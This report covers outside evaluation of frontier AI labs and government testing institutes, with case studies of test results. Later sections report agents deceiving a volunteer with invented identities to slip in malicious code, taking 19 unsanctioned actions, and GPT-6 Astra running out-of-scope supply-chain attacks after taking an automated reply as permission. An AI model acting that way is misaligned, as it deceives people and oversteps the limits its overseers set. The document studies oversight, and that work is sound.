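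If Apollo found nothing and OpenAI declined to confirm the story, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how this limited its conclusions. Readers would learn that something was unresolved, but probably not that an employee had described a dropped test. The report could contain the same sentence whether the rumour was true or false.

The attestation rule lets the company decide whether an account that Apollo can't confirm elsewhere reaches the public. Requiring some confirmation is reasonable, because employees can be wrong about why a manager made a decision. But Apollo could deal with that by reporting the engineer's account without her name and adding OpenAI's reply, as newspapers routinely do.

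METR could investigate this case at OpenAI only if it involved the reinforcement learning run METR was studying. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and design its own searches, so it might find the same behaviour without the dropped test. Transluce's task fits the case best because it assesses whether OpenAI's tests cover enough. Transluce could point out that OpenAI had no test for this kind of sabotage, but it couldn't publish the trial run's score if the run used a model available only to employees. Goodfire would mainly report its findings to OpenAI's own researchers, who might already know about them.

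### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The engineer also has to be willing to talk. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which Balesni had also worked on.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He said the company gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job", according to Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

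Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety bodies that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

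OpenAI says that the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that its investigation found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they described in their letter. In a statement reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company denies ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and says many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group.

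Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't said publicly what the three did. It may have good reasons for that, including fairness to the people involved. But its remaining employees need to know what they can safely tell an evaluator. If they have to guess, a cautious engineer will leave out the dropped test even when she is allowed to mention it. Anthropic's three excluded categories at least give its staff something definite to check.

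The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but OpenAI signed the new agreement with METR about six weeks later. It still tightly controlled which employees Apollo could talk to, and the dismissals give staff another reason to be careful.

### Do OpenAI's terms keep Altman's promise?

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says they fall well short. She told NPR that the assessors have very narrow access, that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees properly, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack. An evaluator can use an agreed list of documents to answer questions it already has, but reading the company's conversations might also reveal a cancelled test that it never thought to ask about.

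thezvi agrees that the terms don't meet the pledge, although he is glad that the assessments are happening and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners. He points out that none of the four tasks is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR's agreement at Anthropic does cover the company's practices. METR had hoped for a broader survey of misalignment at OpenAI too, and OpenAI's announcement acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is narrower than METR's proposal, as Mother Jones noted.

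Balesni wrote that during his last week at OpenAI he saw outside assessors negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why these negotiations were happening, since Altman had already promised employee-like access, and says nobody had a good answer.

Some of the assessors share the critics' view. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on December 4 that Apollo considered the limits too narrow for a credible embedded assessment. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Transluce also said its access wasn't comparable to an employee's.

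OpenAI replies that there are no agreed standards yet for embedded evaluations, and that it wrote its procedures with input from the assessors. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, says the assessors get deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for the claims they are checking. They can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list, and they can ask OpenAI to confirm things they have heard informally. The company presents the programme as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord.

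That defence works for the Accord, but Altman promised more. "Employee-like" can't mean unlimited access, since ordinary employees don't see everything either, but most employees can talk to a colleague without telling management first. METR's terms at Anthropic show that a frontier developer can offer something much closer to what Altman promised. OpenAI hasn't delivered employee-like access, though it could fairly call its programme a first step towards it.

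### The first findings

The first results from inside these companies come from exercises that predate the October and November agreements. As of December 4, Apollo was still planning its public reports.

In the summer pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood found several vulnerabilities in the company's internal monitoring that its own staff had missed, which is a good argument for letting outsiders in. OpenAI said it had patched all those that affected the safeguards it was using, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes. To do that, they would have needed another visit or an agreement that continued after the report was finished.

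Evaluators working inside a company can have too little time to review everything they are given access to. In the Hugging Face investigation, two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood had two days at OpenAI at first and six in total, or at most 18 working days between them. They had so much material, which more access would have added to, that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They considered the agents far less reliable than human researchers, and Greenblatt said their output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

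METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on its eleven-week study of the pace of research at Anthropic, and they held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The study was separate from the work of METR's embedded team, as Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained in a statement reprinted by ETV Bharat. Its publication terms were weaker than the embedded team's because Anthropic's redactions weren't limited to categories fixed beforehand.

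METR could say, for example, that it had seen no significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress, as Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported. But thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so an outside expert would have little chance of noticing if METR had overlooked one, such as a shortage of chips.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss. Readers can see roughly where the gaps are, which they couldn't do after the summer pilot at OpenAI. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

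## How do government institutes get access and test models?

In the United Kingdom and the United States, government institutes can test unreleased models only because developers let them. The institutes test what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. They don't check whether a developer has followed its own safety framework, and they don't approve or certify models. In the European Union, the AI Office has been able to demand access to a model since August 2026, and the European Commission, which it is part of, can fine a developer that refuses.

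### Two institutes and a regulator

The UK government created its AI Safety Institute after it hosted the first major AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. The institute describes itself as a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority use of the government's supercomputers. Its main job is to tell governments what risks advanced AI poses, and it tests leading models before and after release to find out.

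The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he said of earlier rules, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards."

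The government renamed CAISI again in autumn 2026, around the time President Trump told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, though the older name is still more familiar. NIST's page on the center lists almost the same duties that Lutnick announced in 2025. The center makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and assesses models from rival countries.

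CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

The AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model to check whether the developer is complying, if the developer's documents haven't settled the question, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Office can ask for more access than an ordinary user has, including source code, and can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. If the Office finds a serious risk, the Commission can restrict the model or order its withdrawal.

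The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026, but the AI Office doesn't appear to have announced an evaluation under Article 92. It may prefer to start with written questions, which the Act also allows and which require fewer specialists. Its small contract with METR suggests it will get some of its expertise from the same few organisations that developers use.

| | UK AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
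|---|---|---|---|
| How does it get a model? | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Legal power to request access, with fines for refusal |
| Can it stop a release? | No | No | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| Does it check whether developers follow rules? | No | No | Yes, the rules of the AI Act |
| Does it publish its findings? | Yes, selectively | Reportedly told to stop in June 2026 | Apparently no model evaluations so far |

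### What developers have agreed to

UK AISI has agreements with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to test their models before release, according to the *AI Security Institute* entry in Kris Yotam's wiki. The institute says its work with companies also gives it "privileged access to their development approaches", so in some cases it learns more than a tester who sees only the finished model.

CAISI's predecessor announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reported that CAISI has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models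 that were still unreleased. The agreements cover tests before and after release, and allow testing in classified environments. NIST presented them as a way to share information and encourage voluntary improvements. NIST didn't announce any right for CAISI to publish its findings.

President Trump added a second route, for cybersecurity only, in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order requires agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then choose to give the government access, on terms that protect the developer's confidential information, for up to 30 days before showing the model to other trusted partners.

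The White House said on August 3 that it had finalised its voluntary framework for testing AI models. It didn't release the document, the measures it would use or a starting date, as Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The document was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the 30 days a developer must offer to take part, or what happens if it offers less.

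### A test from start to finish

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in five weeks, and an institute wants to know whether the model could help an amateur make a chemical weapon.

The institute and the developer first agree on the scope. The developer offers 15 working days, so the institute drops its plan to test hacking as well. A later statement that "the institute tested the model" would therefore not be evidence about hacking. (Trump's order sets a maximum of 30 days, which would contain 20 to 22 working days, about the minimum that a voluntary standard in the field recommends.) When they agree on the scope is also the best time to agree on what the institute can publish, because neither side knows yet whether the results will be embarrassing.

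The developer then provides the model. NIST says developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which let it test what the model is capable of. To find out how easily the public could use those capabilities, the institute also needs the version with its safeguards on. If the developer keeps training the model after providing it, the institute will have tested something slightly different from what customers get. It should at least repeat a sample of its tests on the final version.

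Next, the institute needs questions to test the model with. CAISI helped the company Scale AI develop DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions. Experts wrote the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. They are deliberately ambiguous, in that a chemist might need the same procedure to make a useful material or a dangerous one. The test can therefore measure both how much a model helps and whether it detects the danger. Scale AI keeps the questions private so that developers can't train their models on them, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

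If the model runs on the developer's servers, every test question passes through the developer's computers. To keep the questions private, the institute needs either a promise that nobody will save them or a copy of the model on its own machines. The choice of partner also matters, because a developer may own part of the partner company. Meta, which develops frontier models, agreed in June 2025 to buy 49% of Scale.

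The institute must then get the best performance it can from the model, using good prompts, chemistry software and perhaps a search engine. It has only days to learn what works, compared with the developer's months. If the institute gets a lower score than the developer did, the most likely explanation is that it used the model less well. A higher score is more informative because it shows that the developer missed something.

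The institute also needs many attempts at each task. If a model fails a task in all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% (with 95% confidence, because 0.74^10 is about 0.05). If it fails all of 100 attempts, the upper limit falls to 3%. If the institute has 50 long tasks and each attempt costs $200 in computing, 100 attempts at each task would cost $1 million for one model, a tenth of CAISI's yearly budget. CAISI could accept free computing from the developer, but it would then depend on the developer for that too.

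Staff must also read every step the model took, because a final score can miss mistakes that are visible only there. Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of AI agents, told the Associated Press that an agent can appear to book a flight correctly while making a huge mistake along the way.

The institute then needs to compare the model's score with what people can do. A score of 60% would be much more alarming if professional chemists averaged 45% on the same questions than if they averaged 95%. Even a model that beats the chemists may not help an amateur, who still has to buy the ingredients and handle them safely. To measure how much the model helps amateurs, the institute could give 40 of them the model and another 40 only the internet, and set both groups a harmless task that needs similar skills. If 12 people succeed with the model and 6 without it, the model may have doubled their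 chances, but with groups this small the difference could easily be luck. A larger trial would give a clearer answer, but would probably take more than 15 working days.

Finally, the institute tells the developer what it found. If it has discovered a prompt that gets around the safeguards, the developer can block it before release. The institute should then test again, because the developer may have blocked one wording and left many others that work. When the institute publishes a summary, it has good reason to leave out the prompt, but less reason to leave out how many days it had for testing, which version it tested, or whether the developer fixed the problem.

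### What a government knows that a private tester doesn't

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argues that only governments can run national security evaluations, because these need very sensitive knowledge. This is an overstatement, since SecureBio and other private groups test models for biological and cyber dangers without state secrets. But the claim is probably true of nuclear weapons and partly true of chemical ones.

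Suppose a model suggests three ways to make a nerve agent. A private chemist might find all three plausible. A government specialist might know that an old weapons programme tried two of them and failed, and that the third works. The specialist would rate this model as more dangerous than one that suggested only the two failed methods, while the chemist might rate both models similarly.

Both institutes are well placed to find such specialists. UK AISI's interim director, Adam Beaumont, was the chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. CAISI runs the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from across the American government who can take part in its evaluations.

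Secret knowledge also makes the results harder to use. If the institute tells the developer which of the three methods works, it reveals the secret. It might say only that the model is dangerous, but then the developer would have to decide how to fix a problem it can't see. The public would learn even less. Executive Order 14409 allows the government to share its classified cyber assessments with developers "as appropriate" but doesn't require a public version.

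### Do institutes check frameworks or approve models?

The two institutes test models and safeguards. Their results can help a developer decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, but the developer still makes the decision. For example, UK AISI could report that a model broke into 60 practice networks, but it wouldn't rule on whether this met OpenAI's definition of Critical, whether the Safety Advisory Group had seen the result, or whether the chief executive had ignored the group's advice. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come much closer to checking a developer's case for safety, even though METR has no public authority.

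A developer can't honestly present an institute's test as an official approval. UK AISI describes its work as testing, research and advice, none of which gives it the power to license a model. In the US, Trump's order explicitly says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or clearance before release.

In June 2026 the Trump administration nevertheless forced Anthropic to disable its newest models, according to PBS News' *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. Amazon's chief executive had told the White House that researchers had found a way around the safeguards of one of them, Fable 5. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reported that Lutnick lifted the restrictions nearly three weeks later and said Anthropic had dealt with the government's concerns. The directive came from the White House, and CAISI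 has no power to issue one. A developer can therefore go through CAISI's tests without learning whether the government will object to the release.

The AI Office is the only one of the three that can check compliance. It checks against the AI Act, so it couldn't punish a company merely for breaking a voluntary promise. But companies that sign the EU's code of practice must write a safety framework and follow it, so in practice the Office could end up checking whether a developer followed its own framework.

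### How independent are the institutes?

The institutes have strong financial independence from developers. Developers don't pay UK AISI or CAISI for a favourable result, and neither institute needs a consulting contract to survive. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, but Congress would decide the amount of funding, and OpenAI couldn't withdraw it after a harsh report.

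Access is a weaker point because the agreements are voluntary. An institute that annoys a developer could have its next test delayed by two weeks, so it has the same reason as METR to stay on good terms. A government has more ways to respond than a nonprofit, since it can propose a law or complain in public. But those are drastic responses to a short delay, and a developer may reasonably expect the institute to tolerate it.

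Many of the people who can do this work have come from the companies they now examine. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led a team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The institute presents this as a strength, saying it combines the authority of government with the "expertise and agility of the private sector". Readers would still want to know whether former developer staff have kept any shares in those companies, and how long they must wait before testing a former employer's model.

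The Trump administration took a harsher view of such a career, at least in one case. Collin Burns left as CAISI's director in April 2026, within a week of starting. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the Washington Post reported that officials removed him after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time, so his removal may not reflect a strict rule on conflicts of interest. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that, according to a Commerce Department official, Fall's appointment had always been interim. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has also led CAISI since then.

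The two governments also want their AI industries to succeed. CAISI must act as the industry's main contact in government and guard American companies against "burdensome" foreign regulation. Staff who argue that European rules are unnecessary may not welcome a colleague's report that an American model is dangerous. *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics* (Carvao, 2025) describes the 2025 renaming as a move away from public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. The British government has a milder version of the same conflict. It announced UK AISI's new name alongside an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services, and Leung also advises the prime minister on AI.

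Governments can also control what their institutes publish. In June 2026 officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they carried out Trump's order, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Budd raised the matter with the White House in a letter of June 30 (Senator Budd's office, 2026). In November, Associated Press reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

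CAISI still publishes a little. It has assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16, and in October it helped write voluntary advice on what developers should do when AI agents break their rules during training or tests, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. But readers can't use advice on handling incidents to judge how dangerous a particular American model is. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), by contrast, still publishes research. On October 26 it reported that one safeguard for open-weight biological models was effective but might not survive further training.

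Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. The June directive suggests the White House could also exaggerate findings about a company it dislikes. Others think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money. The White House didn't answer specific questions about CAISI, but said Trump had ordered his science advisers to write a report on AI's risks.

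In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes a way to partly remedy the lack of outside review of the classified cyber tests. She objects that the NSA director helps to set the threshold for a covered model and then decides which models meet it, and nobody outside checks for mistakes. She would have the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the tests. These centres have the clearances and secure buildings, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't rely on developers' money. Their assessments would be independent of the developers but less so of the government, because the NSA is part of the Defense Department.

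Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, wants a law that makes CAISI a permanent part of NIST. That would make it harder for a president to abolish CAISI, but it wouldn't by itself stop officials from holding back a report. Congress could also require CAISI to publish a summary of each evaluation within a fixed time after the model's release, removing secrets and giving the reason for each removal. Developers might then offer CAISI less access, since they can still refuse. The AI Office could commit to publishing the same kind of summaries without that risk, because developers can't lawfully refuse its requests.

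## What have government tests shown about developers' claims?

Government institutes have mostly confirmed what developers say their models can do, at least in hacking. Most published tests of named models in 2026 were about hacking. The institutes have given less support to claims about how the models behave. OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope, but UK AISI found the opposite in a simulation.

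| Models and date of the report | What the developer claimed | How the government's result compares |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April and May 2026 | It is exceptionally good at finding security flaws | Confirms it for weakly defended networks |
| GPT-5.5, May 2026 | It needs less guidance and keeps working until it finishes | Fits the claim, for one kind of task |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as low | Measured something else, by accident |
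| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | It stays within its authorised scope better than Sol | Contradicts it in one simulation |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, December 2026 | Both meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity | Supports it, without active defenders |

### A 32-step attack

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and suggested it was too dangerous to release publicly. UK AISI published its own results within about a week.

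UK AISI first gave Mythos Preview short hacking challenges, in which the model had to exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data. It succeeded 73% of the time at expert level, where no model had completed a challenge before April 2025. But each challenge tests one skill, and a real attacker has to combine dozens of steps. The institute had therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 computers. A full attack takes 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it.

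According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the entire attack on AISI's simulated network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. But the network was an easy target, because nobody was defending it and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

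Willison (2026) wrote in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* that the test supported Anthropic's claims about the model's ability to find vulnerabilities. Quinn wrote that it was still unclear whether the model was the fundamental threat Anthropic described. Both readings are fair, because a model can be excellent at finding flaws and still fail against a company that notices the attack.

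In May, UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. OpenAI says in its system card that GPT-5.5 asks for less guidance, uses tools more effectively and keeps going until it has finished. The test supports this description for cyberattacks, but three completed attacks are weak evidence about the office work that OpenAI mainly had in mind.

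### What ten attempts can show

The difference between 3 and 6 successes in 10 attempts doesn't show that the newer Mythos Preview was twice as good as the old one. A model that succeeds half the time could get either result by chance.

A 95% Wilson interval gives a range of true success rates that fit the result reasonably well. If *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of attempts and *z* is 1.96, the interval is:

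(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 3 out of 10, this comes to 0.356 ± 0.248. The table also shows what the results would be if the institute had seen the same percentages in 50 attempts.

| Successes | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 11–60% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 31–83% |
| 15 of 50 (hypothetical) | 30% | 19–44% |
| 30 of 50 (hypothetical) | 60% | 46–72% |

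With ten attempts each, the intervals overlap a lot. Overlap doesn't prove that two rates are the same, so a direct comparison is better. If the two versions were equally capable, the newer one would get at least 6 of their 9 combined successes by chance about 18% of the time. The difference between 3 and 6 therefore doesn't show that the model improved. Identical scores also don't show that GPT-5.5 and the first Mythos Preview were equally good.

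The newer version was probably better, but the results from The Last Ones alone couldn't establish that. In UK AISI's tests, it also completed Cooling Tower, a second simulated network that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. The April version had got stuck in Cooling Tower's ordinary office systems before reaching the industrial ones.

For a security decision, the exact rate may not matter much. Even if the true rate were 11%, the bottom of the interval for 3 successes in 10 attempts, an attacker who could try ten times unnoticed would have about a 69% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.89^10). The models might also do better with more tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write). UK AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that point.

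UK AISI's shorter tests had become too easy. It uses them to measure models' time horizons, as METR does, but at an 80% success rate instead of 50%. In February it estimated that these horizons were doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November estimate of 8 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. But only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. AISI said it couldn't tell whether the two models were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

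### Nineteen actions nobody asked for

In July 2026, UK AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models to compare an old simulated network with a new one. It gave the agents internet access to download tools and switched off the developers' classifiers against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, disclosed that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across 10 of the runs.

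In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented online identities to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, spread over 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). A Wilson interval would be inappropriate for these rates because it assumes that the runs are independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with accounts and materials that later agents found and used, so some of the ten runs may have gone wrong only because an earlier one had.

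UK AISI's mistakes also affected the result. In some runs, its instructions wrongly led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the permitted scope. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

The institute designed its test to compare two simulated networks, not to check any developer's claim about behaviour. Anthropic's August risk report rated the risk from misalignment as low, but it described the company's models as of July 15, ten days before the first of these actions. Nineteen actions by agents trying to finish a task don't refute that rating, though they show that a current model could deceive real people for days without being instructed to. Anthropic's next estimate will have to account for this.

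In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents from its own cybersecurity tests. Claude had been falsely told that it was in a simulation without internet access, so it had some reason to think its targets weren't real. That excuse fits the British case less well because the agent was deliberately given internet access, though UK AISI couldn't establish when the agent understood that its actions were real. Anthropic left the British case out of its assessment and said it planned to study it separately.

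The incident was also embarrassing for the institute, which had not been monitoring the agents as they worked. The actions began on July 25, and its security team noticed them on July 28 through general monitoring of network traffic. The team then stopped all the runs within about an hour. UK AISI has since promised live monitoring and tighter control of internet access, and it intends to have METR review the incident.

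### Astra and the limits of its authority

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, it claimed in the system card that the model was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had good evidence for this. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. Unlike Sol, it had also left the forbidden targets alone in OpenAI's recreation of the Hugging Face incident.

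UK AISI tested the same models in a simulation with no connection to real systems, again with the classifiers off. Astra completed a supply-chain attack on software outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). A supply-chain attack corrupts software that the real target relies on. When the institute rewrote the instructions to list exactly what was in scope, Astra still occasionally completed such an attack.

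The percentages would fit 14 of 48 runs for Astra and 3 of 48 for Sol. If those were the counts, the 95% intervals would be 18–43% for Astra and 2–17% for Sol. These intervals don't overlap, so chance would be a poor explanation for the difference.

The conflict with OpenAI's results may have arisen because the two organisations tempted the models in different ways. OpenAI's test resembled the attack on Hugging Face, and UK AISI's resembled its own July incident. A developer that knows about one kind of failure may fix it without fixing a related one. An attack also requires skill as well as willingness, and Sol may have failed at some attacks that Astra could finish. But the institute found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned activity at a higher rate overall.

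Astra was more cautious in one respect. It often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. This is still a serious failure, though less serious than attacking without asking.

Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reported that the company's system card included UK AISI's finding that Astra would go out of scope in a minority of cases, even with explicit instructions. OpenAI's opening summary did not mention the finding. UK AISI published its own account on September 28, 25 days after the release.

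OpenAI's claim may well be true of everyday coding, where an agent can usually finish its task honestly. But the British result shows that it doesn't hold for some difficult hacking tasks, where an agent that ignores its instructions could do the most damage.

### A network without a planted way in

OpenAI based its Critical rating for Astra partly on attacks against individual programs, including a browser and an operating system. UK AISI tested whether Astra could take over a whole network.

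UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated research company with much better security than The Last Ones. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on security, helped review the design. UK AISI had planted no route for the attacker to find and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* quotes UK AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

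*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the range on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, and Sol never succeeded. A typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. These results fit OpenAI's description of the GPT-6.2 models in the system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, as its most capable yet for cybersecurity.

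The Wilson interval for 12 out of 12 is 76–100%, so a model with a perfect record could still fail occasionally. Success in "every completed run" is harder to interpret because it leaves out unfinished runs. If a model started 12 runs and finished 8, all successfully, its success rate would be 100% of completed runs but 67% of all runs. The unfinished runs might have stopped for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a server crash, or because the model was making no progress.

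These results support OpenAI's claim that Astra can attack hardened systems without a human directing each step. But the network had only automated protection, with no human or AI security team to respond to an intrusion. UK AISI had also turned off some Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation. It had avoided planting a way in, but a mistake in the network's configuration left part of one open, which gave the models a better starting position than it had intended.

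Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own, because many of those networks have worse security than the simulated one. But he said the test wasn't proof that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

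### Testing Chinese models without asking

The institutes need a developer's permission to test an unreleased American model. They can test models such as GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4-Pro without permission because the developers have published the weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

An institute that has a model's weights can run the model on its own computers, so the developer never sees the questions. It can make as many attempts as its budget allows, train the model to stop refusing requests, and examine the model's internals. The developer can't cut the test short or replace the model with a newer version halfway through, and other researchers can download the same weights and repeat the work. The institute also doesn't have to negotiate with the developer over publishing its results.

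But it can't ask the staff how they trained the model or see which internal tests it failed. It also starts after the release, when a warning can help people defend themselves but can't keep the model from spreading.

In July 2026, UK AISI reported that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as closed frontier models released 4 to 7 months before them. For most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months. The comparison used 70 short tasks, according to The Decoder. On another test, The Last Ones, the Chinese models were further behind. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than the even older Claude Sonnet 4.5.

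UK AISI and CAISI also jointly tested Kimi K3, another Chinese model. AISI reported that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models. CAISI has a political interest in that conclusion because it also promotes American industry. British participation makes the result more credible, though Britain is a close ally of the United States.

In these tests, the institutes compared Chinese models with American ones. They didn't test the developers' claims, and the comparison doesn't establish whether a model has crossed its own developer's threshold or has adequate safeguards. A model six months behind the frontier could still be dangerous if frontier models were already dangerous six months ago.

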